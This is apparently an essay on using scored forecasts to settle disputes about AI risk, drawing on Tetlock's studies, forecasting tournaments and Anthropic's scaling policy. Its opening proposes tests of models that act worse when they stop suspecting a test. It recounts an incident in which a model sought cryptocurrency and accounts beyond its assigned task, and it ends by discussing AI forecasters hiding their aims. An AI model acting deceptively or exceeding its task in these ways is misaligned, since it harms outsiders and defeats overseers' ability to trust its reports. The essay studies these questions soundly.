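A third test would update the red-door example. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models learned different values, so the training examples alone didn't determine what they learned. An independent team could write 20 pairs of goals, one intended and one accidental, that call for the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. Forecasters would predict whether a large model will follow the intended goal in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, and in more pairs than a small model does. Belrose and Pope's theory implies that it will, since larger models should understand better what people mean. Yudkowsky's implies no reliable improvement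 over the small model, and Hubinger and colleagues' implies that the result will vary with how easy each goal is to learn. Christiano's implies that the accidental goal will often win if it is easier to measure. The camps would dispute the list of goals, because whoever writes it can make the test easy or nearly impossible, so they could instead split the writing between them.

Testers could also check how a model behaves when it stops suspecting a test. They would find the internal activity that accompanies the model's suspicion that its alignment is being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model attacks at least twice as often. For comparison, they would suppress some unrelated activity by the same amount, in case any interference makes the model behave badly. A deceptive system of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described should behave much worse, and Yudkowsky and the second part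 of Christiano's story suggest the same for very capable models. Belrose and Pope should expect little change. However, the testers might also suppress the model's belief that it is in a simulation, which could make it more careful and hide the effect. They would have to show that they can suppress the suspicion of a test without changing that belief.

The last question concerns real incidents. By the end of 2028, will an independent investigator conclude that a model which harmed outsiders was pursuing a goal unrelated to its assigned task? METR could be the judge, since Anthropic has already agreed to let it investigate the four incidents. Belrose and Pope should give this a low probability. Yudkowsky, Hubinger and colleagues, and Christiano in the second part of his story should all give it a higher one, though they might add that a capable enough system would avoid getting caught, in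 which case a "no" would count only slightly against them. The criteria would also have to define "unrelated". During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to open the email account required to upload the package. An investigator who saw only the search for money might have thought the model was pursuing money for its own sake.

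## Do people give up a worldview when its forecasts fail?

If the camps agreed to tests like these, each would lose some of them. Studies of experts and scientists suggest that most people on the losing side would keep their worldview and find a reason to discount the result. A worldview can still lose influence, because newcomers, funders and officials have less reason to defend it.

### Tetlock's political experts

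Philip Tetlock ran the longest study of how experts respond to failed forecasts. Over almost 20 years he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on subjects such as ethnic conflict, emerging markets and the risk of war. He had to promise the experts anonymity before they would take part, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Most had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience, according to *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the 2005 book that reported the results. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert divided ten points among them.

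The experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome one chance in three. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple extrapolation from the recent past, and far worse than statistical models. Experts with more experience were no more accurate, nor were those forecasting in their own field. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the comparison with chance was too harsh, because Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so a random guesser could not pick an absurd one. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the experts did worse than simple extrapolation.

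Only the experts' style of thinking made much difference to their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while "foxes" know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine conflicting evidence. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

Part of the reason is that hedgehogs learned less from surprises. Tetlock asked experts how likely an event was if their own view of the world was right and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He used their answers to calculate how much each expert should change their mind once the outcome was known. When the outcome surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. Some hedgehogs became more confident in their original view.

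Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a worldview, and thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening if the worldview is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. If the event doesn't happen, the expert should divide the odds on the worldview by six (0.6/0.1), which lowers their confidence from 80% to 40%. The table follows three hypothetical experts through four independent failed forecasts of this kind.

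| Confidence in the worldview | Expert who updates fully | Expert who moves 59% of the way | Expert who moves 19% of the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After one miss | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| After two | 10% | 34% | 64% |
| After three | 2% | 18% | 57% |
| After four | 0.3% | 10% | 49% |

A typical hedgehog would therefore need four clear failures before judging the worldview more likely false than true, when one should have been enough. Few camps in the AI dispute have four resolved forecasts that clearly followed from their worldview.

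Experts of both kinds also forecast as if their own view were certain to be right. The expert in the example should say 80%, the average of 90% and 40% weighted by confidence in the worldview. Collins reports that hardly anyone made this adjustment without prompting, so most would have said 90%. Afterwards, many remembered giving a higher probability to what happened than they had, which left them with less reason to reconsider their worldview.

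The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes'. It beat 95% of individual hedgehogs because their extreme errors partly cancelled out, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. Judging a camp by its most confident spokesperson may therefore underestimate what its members collectively know.

Foxes had their own weakness, a tendency to find too many outcomes plausible. Tetlock asked some of the experts whether Quebec would leave Canada, then asked them to estimate the chances of many detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions. Those chances should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158% across these experts and 209% among the foxes. When the foxes scaled their answers back to 100%, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. People who can see the case for many outcomes can easily overestimate their chances,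 and someone who reads a dozen vivid scenarios about AI could make the same mistake.

### What experts said after a miss

By the end of the study, experts who had started out confident in their forecasting sounded like radical sceptics about whether anyone could forecast politics. They also defended their specific failed forecasts with arguments that would work equally well for failed forecasts about AI. The examples in the table are invented.

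| Defence | How it might sound in a dispute about AI |
|---|---|
| It almost happened | "The model would have escaped if one engineer hadn't been working late." |
| Only the timing was wrong | "Superintelligence is still coming, just three years later than I said." |
| Something outside the theory intervened | "Nobody could have foreseen the chip embargo." |
| It was the right mistake to make | "It's better to warn people too early than too late." |
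| The period was too short | "Judge me in 2050." |

Any of these may be true, but Tetlock had evidence that the experts applied them unfairly. They often said their own predictions had nearly come true, yet almost none excused a rival on the same grounds. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to give hedgehogs credit for near misses and for erring on the side of caution, they still finished behind the foxes. Some hedgehogs said they understood the long-run trends and had only got the short-run details wrong. But the hedgehogs came from every part of the political spectrum and expected incompatible futures, so most had to be wrong about the long run too.

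Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs usually belong to a political or theoretical movement, and that its supporters help them come up with excuses. This may explain why a worldview can survive failed forecasts better than any one person's confidence in it, since members of a movement don't have to invent a defence on their own.

The timing defence is the hardest to assess, because a forecaster who was early may still be right later. A forecaster who keeps saying "soon" gives no date by which the forecast can be judged wrong. Kokotajlo's changing dates for AGI avoid most of this problem, since each revision came with new probabilities that a judge can score.

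### Better forecasters

Tetlock's experts had little reason to try hard, since most answered a survey quickly and no one would learn who had done badly. In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started a tournament in which five research teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. Its best combined forecasts gave the correct outcome more than a 50% chance on 86.2% of the scored days and questions. They were about 60% more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from volunteers who worked alone without training.

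The project randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions to test what improved accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training in probability and common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and that working in teams or prediction markets added roughly another 10%. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts added 35%. Each year, the project also put the top 2% of forecasters into their own teams. These superforecasters did not slip back towards the average, although sceptics had expected them to once their luck ran out.

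The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment later ran a similar tournament with 1,375 participants. Its questions took an average of 521 days to resolve, about four times as long as the American ones. Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* reports that the best 2% of the Norwegian forecasters, without training or teams, did about as well as the American superforecasters had with their initial forecasts. Finding talented people may therefore matter more than teaching them, at least for initial forecasts.

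These results show that people can become better forecasters, but they are little evidence of what happens to theories. Participants answered questions about oil prices or the leadership of Zimbabwe, and few had built a career on a theory that implied particular answers. A participant could become a top forecaster by dropping every grand theory they had. Tetlock and colleagues recognise the difference between testing theories and testing theorists. They propose that rival camps stake their reputations on opposite predictions, and they expect pressure on the losers to build with each defeat. This was a hope when they wrote it in 2014. The 2022 tournament on existential risk was a chance to see how opposing groups would behave.

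### Four months of paid argument

The 2022 tournament gave experts and superforecasters good reason to persuade each other. The organisers paid cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, gives its estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

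| Group | Before the discussion | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The gap narrowed because the experts lowered their figure, while the superforecasters moved away from them. Karger puts little weight on the experts' change, which may have been a response to the news, and describes persuasion overall as "largely a wash".

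The organisers found this puzzling, because if each group is honest and competent, its opinion is evidence and the other group should move towards it. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions too distant for any result to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

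Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement mostly blamed the format. They debated in written threads with a dozen or so largely anonymous teammates. One recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the details by then. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Some of the arguments were also poor. Karger remembers experts citing philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates, and superforecasters answering that these were only one philosopher's opinion.

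The format can't be the main reason, though, because the adversarial collaboration of 2023 used regular video calls and moved people no further. A simpler explanation is that nothing happened during either project to show who was right. Participants heard arguments, many of them familiar, but did not see their own forecasts fail. Events seem to move people more than arguments do. The superforecasters on the institute's standing panel raised their estimates of AI's impact noticeably within a year, after AI had repeatedly beaten expectations.

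A probability of extinction may also be a poor measure of what someone believes. The organisers asked members of the public the same question, and the median answer was 2%. When they showed people the chances of several rare events before asking, the median fell to one in 30 million. This change to the questionnaire reduced the estimate by a factor of 600,000, while four months of argument had only halved the experts' estimate. Some respondents were apparently choosing the lowest number on the list. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, but Karger's team had not tried the same experiment on them. If their answers depend even slightly on how the question is presented, two groups' forecasts could converge without anyone having changed their mind.

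### Two theories of consciousness

Neuroscientists with rival theories of consciousness have gone further than the AI camps by agreeing on a test before they saw the results. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its proponents expect to find it mostly towards the back of the brain. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the rival predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the results appeared in *Nature*.

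*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested both theories. Proponents of each theory helped to design the experiment and set the criteria for passing, while neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity in three ways.

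| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the back, as predicted | At the front for faces against objects, but mostly not for the direction a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Some areas at the back stayed active throughout, as predicted | The front responded when the picture appeared, but generally not when it vanished, as the theory required |
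| Which areas synchronise? | The predicted lasting synchrony at the back was missing | Frontal and early visual areas synchronised, which fits the theory |

Each theory therefore failed on something its proponents had called important. The missing response at the front of the brain is a particular problem for workspace theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that the same sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared, so the equipment was clearly sensitive enough to detect a response. Yet the researchers declined to declare a winner, and proponents of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data.

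Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen that something like this might happen. Both theories have an abstract core, which scientists can't yet test directly, and a proposal about which parts of the brain carry it out. After a bad result, proponents can change the proposal and keep the core, and believers in an AI worldview have the same option.

Rivals may also agree only on tests that neither side minds failing. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration of this kind, explains that every theory has to make a prediction about every experiment, even one designed mainly to test a rival. Some theories can do so only by adding assumptions, so their proponents have little confidence in the prediction. The *Nature* study partly allowed for this by giving more important predictions more weight. But without a probability from each side, readers can't judge from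 a pass or a fail how much to change their minds.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for further tests on monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who support integrated information theory, and Lionel Naccache, who supports global neuronal workspace theory. Both sides' willingness to test their theories again is a partial success, though neither has given up its theory.

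Other scientists who have worked with their opponents behave in much the same way. None of the 29 surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said that the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough. One participant said that people just open their minds a little wider. Scientists whose side lost may have been less willing to answer the survey.

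### When a record does change a field

Forecasting records have sometimes changed a field anyway. In the clearest case, Makridakis's competitions ended the dispute over simple and sophisticated forecasting methods after about twenty years. Comparing it with disputes that lasted longer suggests four conditions that make a field likely to drop views that forecast poorly.

People whose forecasts fail need an alternative before they can give up their approach. Statisticians who accepted that exponential smoothing worked could start using it the next day, and they could keep improving ARIMA until it became competitive. Economists who were unhappy with their models after 2008 had no such alternative, so they repaired the ones they had.

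People need to see repeated forecast failures before they give up a worldview. Klein's defenders could blame the result of his model's test on one year of bad data, but nobody could explain away results from thousands of series over several competitions. The table of hedgehogs' misses supports the same conclusion, since people who update their beliefs by only a fifth as much as they should will still change their minds if the failures continue.

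Both sides also have to accept how the forecasts are judged. In the competitions, anyone could check the errors. The economists who argued over whether inflation was "transitory" had excellent official statistics but had never agreed on what the word meant.

Finally, somebody has to lose something by relying on bad forecasts, as a shop does when it overestimates its sales and is left with unsold stock. A well-known pundit, by contrast, has little to gain from a fair contest and a reputation to lose, as Dan Gardner and Tetlock explain in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011).

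Even organisations that seem to need accuracy don't always adopt methods meant to improve it. American intelligence agencies financed the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, then did not build its methods into their reports. Karger's explanation is that analysts gained little by taking part, because a bad forecast could embarrass them and people might forget a good one. Decision-makers also wanted to know why something would happen, and a crowd's probability came without an explanation. Google, Microsoft and Goldman Sachs all tried prediction markets, and Paal reports that most organisations that tried them stopped. Cost alone doesn't explain this, since the Norwegian tournament cost less than half of one researcher's annual work.

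None of these conditions requires the leading believers to change their minds. The Federal Reserve dropped its main money target in 1987 without first convincing every monetarist. Newcomers can also change a field without converting anyone. Suppose 80% of researchers hold worldview A, the rest hold B, and nobody ever switches. Each year 15% of the researchers in each camp leave, and 70% of their replacements choose B because it has the better record. A's share falls below half in the sixth year. Scientists in the survey of adversaries recommended bringing in junior colleagues because they are often less committed to existing theories.

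Newcomers, funders and officials don't necessarily follow the worldview with the best forecasting record. Tetlock found that the media prefer "hedgehogs", experts who give confident and memorable answers. A worldview could therefore gain followers while its forecasts get worse.

### Which conditions hold for AI risk

Failed forecasts will probably move people between neighbouring positions more often than across the whole AI dispute, because small changes of view are often easier to make. Someone who stops believing in superintelligence by 2028 can adopt a later date and keep every other opinion. Someone who no longer shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty can move towards Christiano's view and carry on with the same research. Moving to Belrose and Pope's 1% is harder for a safety researcher, who might have to explain to colleagues and donors why the work still matters.

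New benchmark scores for AI's abilities come out every few weeks. Experiments on training and investigations of real incidents have started to produce results about alignment too, but the camps have not said beforehand what they expect. Catastrophe itself will not produce a series of results to learn from.

No judge has the trust of every camp. METR comes closest on the speed of AI research, since its estimate led the AI Futures Project to change its own forecasts. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's estimate.

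Many people have a financial stake in being right about some parts of the dispute. An investor who believed Marcus about AI's limits, or Musk about its speed, could lose a fortune within a year or two. Anyone who is wrong about what a superintelligence would aim at faces no such early loss, and a foundation that supports the wrong alignment theory may not find out for decades.

Scored forecasts are therefore most likely to narrow the range of views about how fast AI will improve. They would give a funder little basis for choosing between views of the danger, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to how much participants feared extinction.

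## Should forecasts be required, and by whom?

Funders, journals, AI companies and governments could ask for forecasts even though they can't yet use the scores to decide which view of AI's danger to believe. Whether a requirement would work depends on who imposes it and what they can do about people who refuse.

| Body | Whom it could reach | What it could do about a refusal | Who would escape |
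|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Groups that depend on its grants | Withhold the next payment | Companies, and anyone with other donors |
| Journal or conference | Researchers who want to publish there | Reject the paper | People who argue in books, blogs and podcasts |
| AI company | Its own staff and leaders | Delay a model's release | Rivals, and the company itself if it rewrites its policy |
| Government | Companies in its jurisdiction | Fine them or demand documents | Foreign companies, and critics with a right to free speech |

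In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals imposed a similar requirement when they announced that they would stop publishing clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. The number of trials on the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005, the months around the deadline. Registering a trial is easier than forecasting, since researchers only have to describe what they plan to measure. But an AI conference could require researchers who claim that an alignment method will work on larger models to state the probability that it will pass a named test on the next generation of models. The conference would reject papers that left out the probability, but it would not reject any because the forecast was wrong. This rule would still miss much of the dispute over AI risk, because Yudkowsky and Soares made their case in a book, and Marcus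 writes a newsletter.

Only a government can force an unwilling company to submit forecasts, but it should be wary of requiring them from critics. If a parliamentary committee heard only witnesses who had submitted forecasts, the officials who wrote the questions would partly decide who could speak. The case for requiring forecasts is stronger for AI companies, because they hold evidence that nobody else can see.

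### The threshold Anthropic met in advance

Anthropic has already tied safety measures to a forecast. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company plans extra precautions once AI dramatically speeds up AI research. It would reach this threshold if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach it if it were to "observe or expect" AI's abilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation. For example, if effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed, equal to two normal years of growth.

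On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. There is a good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after researchers have done the work that caused it. Eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had admitted that it had in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

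At the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and attempt ambitious security projects. It also plans to submit its risk reports to at least one outside reviewer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals whatever its competitors do. But Anthropic describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments, so the main consequence of missing one would be some embarrassment.

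Nobody can score the forecast that started this debate. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them and when. Anthropic could have published, for example, an 85% probability that its models will improve at least twice as fast as the baseline over the next twelve months, on a named index and with METR as the judge.

A probability would also show how cautious the company is being. "Expect" could mean anything above 50%, but precautions can be worthwhile at much lower odds. If being unprepared for an acceleration would do five times as much harm as taking the precautions unnecessarily, the company should take them once the probability passes 20%.

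This summer showed how little a yes-or-no ruling can convey. In August, Anthropic reported that the signs pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Public readers learned only that the factor was below two, though a probability could have shown them how close the call was.

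The company also has reasons to skew its forecasts in either direction. Predicting slow progress postpones costly precautions, while predicting fast progress may impress investors. If the company had to publish probabilities, a persistent bias would eventually worsen its score.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic's reasons are hard to examine because it redacted some of its forecasts for future models from METR's November report. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose when redactions affected its conclusions. It noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have resolved the disagreement.

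A company insider may forecast AI progress well because they have already seen next year's model. That makes the insider worth listening to, but it doesn't show that their worldview is better than an outsider's. A fair test would compare insiders with other insiders, or give insiders and outsiders the same confidential briefing.

Companies could at least publish their conclusions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to state its view and those of its senior people in fairly precise terms, even if it has to redact some of the reasons. If a number would help rivals, the company could keep the forecast in a sealed file and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. When the company later opened the file, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had altered it. An outside body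 would need to hold copies of all the files and release them on a fixed date, so that the company couldn't open only the ones that made it look good.

Reviewers can also be blunt about the evidence they are allowed to see. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too vaguely worded. If a company refuses this kind of access, governments can compel it. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee could read the forecasts in private and publish the scores once the outcomes are known.

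### Why first prizes reward exaggeration

A contest can also encourage people to misstate their beliefs, even if the organiser uses a proper scoring rule. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give an example in which two forecasters compete for one prize, which goes to the lower Brier score. Suppose Anna thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and Ben thinks 90% and reports his true belief.

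| Anna's forecast | If the event happens (Anna / Ben) | If it does not (Anna / Ben) | Anna's own estimate of her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, her true belief | 0.04 / 0.01, Ben wins | 0.64 / 0.81, Anna wins | 20% |
| 95% | 0.0025 / 0.01, Anna wins | 0.9025 / 0.81, Ben wins | 80% |

Exaggerating quadruples Anna's chance of the prize but worsens her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games also played for the prize. He explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

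Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. They therefore add a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each starts with a 50% chance. The one with the better Brier score gains half the difference between their scores, and the other loses the same amount. By her own reckoning, Anna now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%.

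However, the draw in this example picks the better forecaster barely more often than a coin toss would. With many independent questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins most often, which almost guarantees that the best forecaster wins. But this version keeps people honest only if the answer to one question wouldn't change their forecasts for the others, and questions about AI progress rarely meet that condition.

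A simpler approach is to pay everyone according to their score instead of offering a single prize. A funder who promised next year's whole budget to the most accurate camp would in effect be offering a single prize, which would give moderate camps a reason to become more extreme.

### Easy questions, copied answers and missing losers

A camp that chooses its own questions can get an excellent Brier score by predicting near-certain events, such as the Sun rising. To prevent this, every camp should answer the same questions and be scored against a naive benchmark. Suppose the question is whether expert reviewers will accept a research paper by AI agents before 2028, in the tests that Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat, and the benchmark forecast is 20%. The table shows three invented forecasts and the difference between each camp's log score and the benchmark's.

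| Camp | Forecast | Score if reviewers accept a paper | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects fast automation of research | 70% | +1.25 | −0.98 |
| Expects slow progress on open-ended work | 10% | −0.69 | +0.12 |
| Copies the benchmark | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Easy questions earn a camp almost no points under this system. If the benchmark gives an event 98% and a camp gives it 99%, the camp gains only 0.01 when the event happens. Copying the consensus earns nothing if the organiser also uses the consensus as a benchmark. But a camp can still copy to avoid being tested, since a score of zero looks respectable beside a rival's loss. The organiser should collect all the forecasts before showing any camp the others', and a funder should treat a score near zero as "untested" unless the camp took positions that could have lost it points.

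People with poor records may also leave, which makes those who remain look skilful. Suppose 64 groups with no skill each guess the answers to six questions that are as unpredictable as coin tosses, and a group quits after its first miss. On average, one group will finish with a perfect record. An organiser can guard against this by publishing how many groups started, keeping the forecasts of those that left, and scoring them when the questions close. A group could still refuse new questions, so its record should also show how many it skipped.

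### Theorists who forecast badly

Some people explain the world well but are bad at putting numbers on it. Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that continents move, later estimated that America and Europe were drifting apart by about 250 centimetres a year, roughly 100 times the real speed. If geologists had been ranked by how well they predicted that speed, those who thought the continents stood still would have beaten him, because zero was much closer to the real speed.

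The problem with that contest would be the question. A better one would have been whether the Atlantic was getting wider at all. Wegener and his critics disagreed about that, and he was right, although it took decades before anyone could measure the change accurately enough. Forecasting requirements should therefore let theorists choose some of the questions and state only which of two results their theory makes more likely. They could leave the probabilities to an experienced forecaster who had checked with them how to interpret the theory. Nobody should lose a grant or a hearing because of a bad score alone, since proponents of a new theory often need several attempts to work out what it predicts.

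With this leniency, a theorist who can always blame the forecaster or the choice of question has the same escape as Tetlock's experts. One way to limit this is to have the theorist approve the forecast beforehand, so that a miss counts against their interpretation no matter who supplied the number.

### Ledgers of famous predictions

Outsiders can keep a record of forecasts without the forecasters' cooperation. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven well-known predictions about AI. By 4 September, the ledger had settled five of them, one as a hit and four as misses.

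| Prediction | Person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Hit |
| Deep learning makes radiologists obsolete within five years of 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton | Miss |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei | Miss |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Miss |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman | Miss |

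The 20% success rate is weak evidence that people exaggerate AI's progress, because five cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Selection is a bigger problem, since the ledger's editors look for the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims attract more attention than modest ones. Suppose people make 80 modest predictions, of which 70% come true, and 20 bold ones, of which 15% do. The overall success rate is 59%, but a ledger of only the bold ones would show 15%.

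All five settled claims were also about AI achieving something by a deadline. They leave out people who expected too little, so anyone relying on them would conclude that AI has advanced more slowly than people expected. But most forecasters in the scored surveys underestimated its progress.

The only hit is also misleading, because Yudkowsky never predicted that AI would win gold. He only gave it a higher probability than Christiano did. He deserves credit for that, but a ledger of hits and misses can't show it. As for Hinton, he said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The ledger grades him on whether the number of radiologists fell. That number rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, so the advice about training was bad, but the headcount doesn't measure how well deep learning reads scans. The test was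 also written long after the 2021 deadline, since the ledger dates from June 2026.

A better ledger would follow a sampling rule, such as including every dated prediction about AI in the public talks of fifty named people. It would also record probabilities and pair each prediction with a rival's. The existing ledger links to its evidence and uses two AI models to check its verdicts, so readers can dispute individual entries. One of the models is Grok, made by a company Musk founded, which makes it an awkward choice for checking verdicts on Musk's predictions.

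### Betting on scientific claims

In his 1995 article *Could Gambling Save Science?*, Robin Hanson proposed a more ambitious way to make people answer for their beliefs, using betting markets on scientific claims. Traders would buy and sell coupons that pay $1 if a judge eventually rules that a claim is true. A price of 30 cents implies about a 30% chance that the claim is true. A scientist who thinks the real chance is 60% can expect to make 30 cents on each coupon, and buying them pushes up the price. People who are often right would win money from those who are often wrong, and so have more to bet with. A foundation could subsidise trading on the questions it most wanted answered.

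Markets of this kind have worked on a small scale. In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported that psychologists had traded on whether other researchers could replicate published experiments. The market was right about 29 of 41 experiments. Unlike many disputes about AI, each replication had a clear result within a reasonable time.

The basic design fails for catastrophe, as scoring rules do, because nobody could collect on a coupon that pays $1 if AI kills everyone. One solution is to pay the worried person first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 would grow to about $129 over those thirteen years, so the deal favours Yudkowsky only if he puts the chance of catastrophe above about 35%. But the terms a borrower will accept also depend on how much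 they want money now, and the lender has to trust that the borrower will be able to repay.

Market prices can mislead when the deadline is distant, even for disasters that people would survive. Suppose a coupon that pays $1 if a disaster happens by 2100 costs 5 cents. A trader who is certain it won't happen would have to tie up 95 cents until 2100 to earn 5, when a savings account would pay far more. The price could therefore stay at 5 cents even if every trader thought the true chance was close to zero. Markets also give insiders an incentive to trade on secrets, or to allow an accident they could have prevented.

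Within these limits, a market could still handle many shorter-term questions about AI, including several about how training affects behaviour. But its price would combine the beliefs of everyone who traded, so we could only learn which camp had been right if someone recorded who bet on what.

### AI forecasters as interpreters

Every remedy so far needs many careful forecasts, and people tire of making them. AI systems could make many of the forecasts instead. A judge could describe Belrose and Pope's worldview to an AI system, tell it to assume the view is correct, and ask for probabilities on 200 questions. The judge could then do the same for every other camp, and vary the wording to check that the answers were stable.

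AI systems are now good enough at forecasting to make this worth trying. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally skilled, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. The choice of bot matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. People still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

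Other results are consistent with this. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several models were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI from the company Preseen came third, behind two people, in a seasonal Metaculus contest of about fifty questions. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close, though he has since started working with Preseen.

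Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of these systems may be copying prices from prediction markets. It cites a finding that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, but the objection matters here because no market prices events on the assumption that Yudkowsky is right. A bot that had learned mainly to find and adjust market prices could do well in contests and still be useless at working out what a worldview implies.

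The judge can test whether the bot represents each camp faithfully by having the camp's members read a mix of the bot's answers and their colleagues' answers, without knowing which are which. If they find the bot's answers just as faithful to their view, the judge could use it for that camp. The questions must also resolve after the bot's training ended, or its training data may include the outcomes.

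Asking AI systems directly about AI risk is more troubling. Developers could, deliberately or not, train their models to play down the dangers of the developers' own products. Many bots also use the same few underlying models, so averaging their forecasts may not remove a shared mistake. And if the pessimists are right that a system can hide its aims, its reassurance is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI forecaster is hiding its aims, that such a system would always give a reassuring answer, and that an honest one would do so half the time. A reassuring answer should then raise the reader's estimate of hidden aims to 33%.

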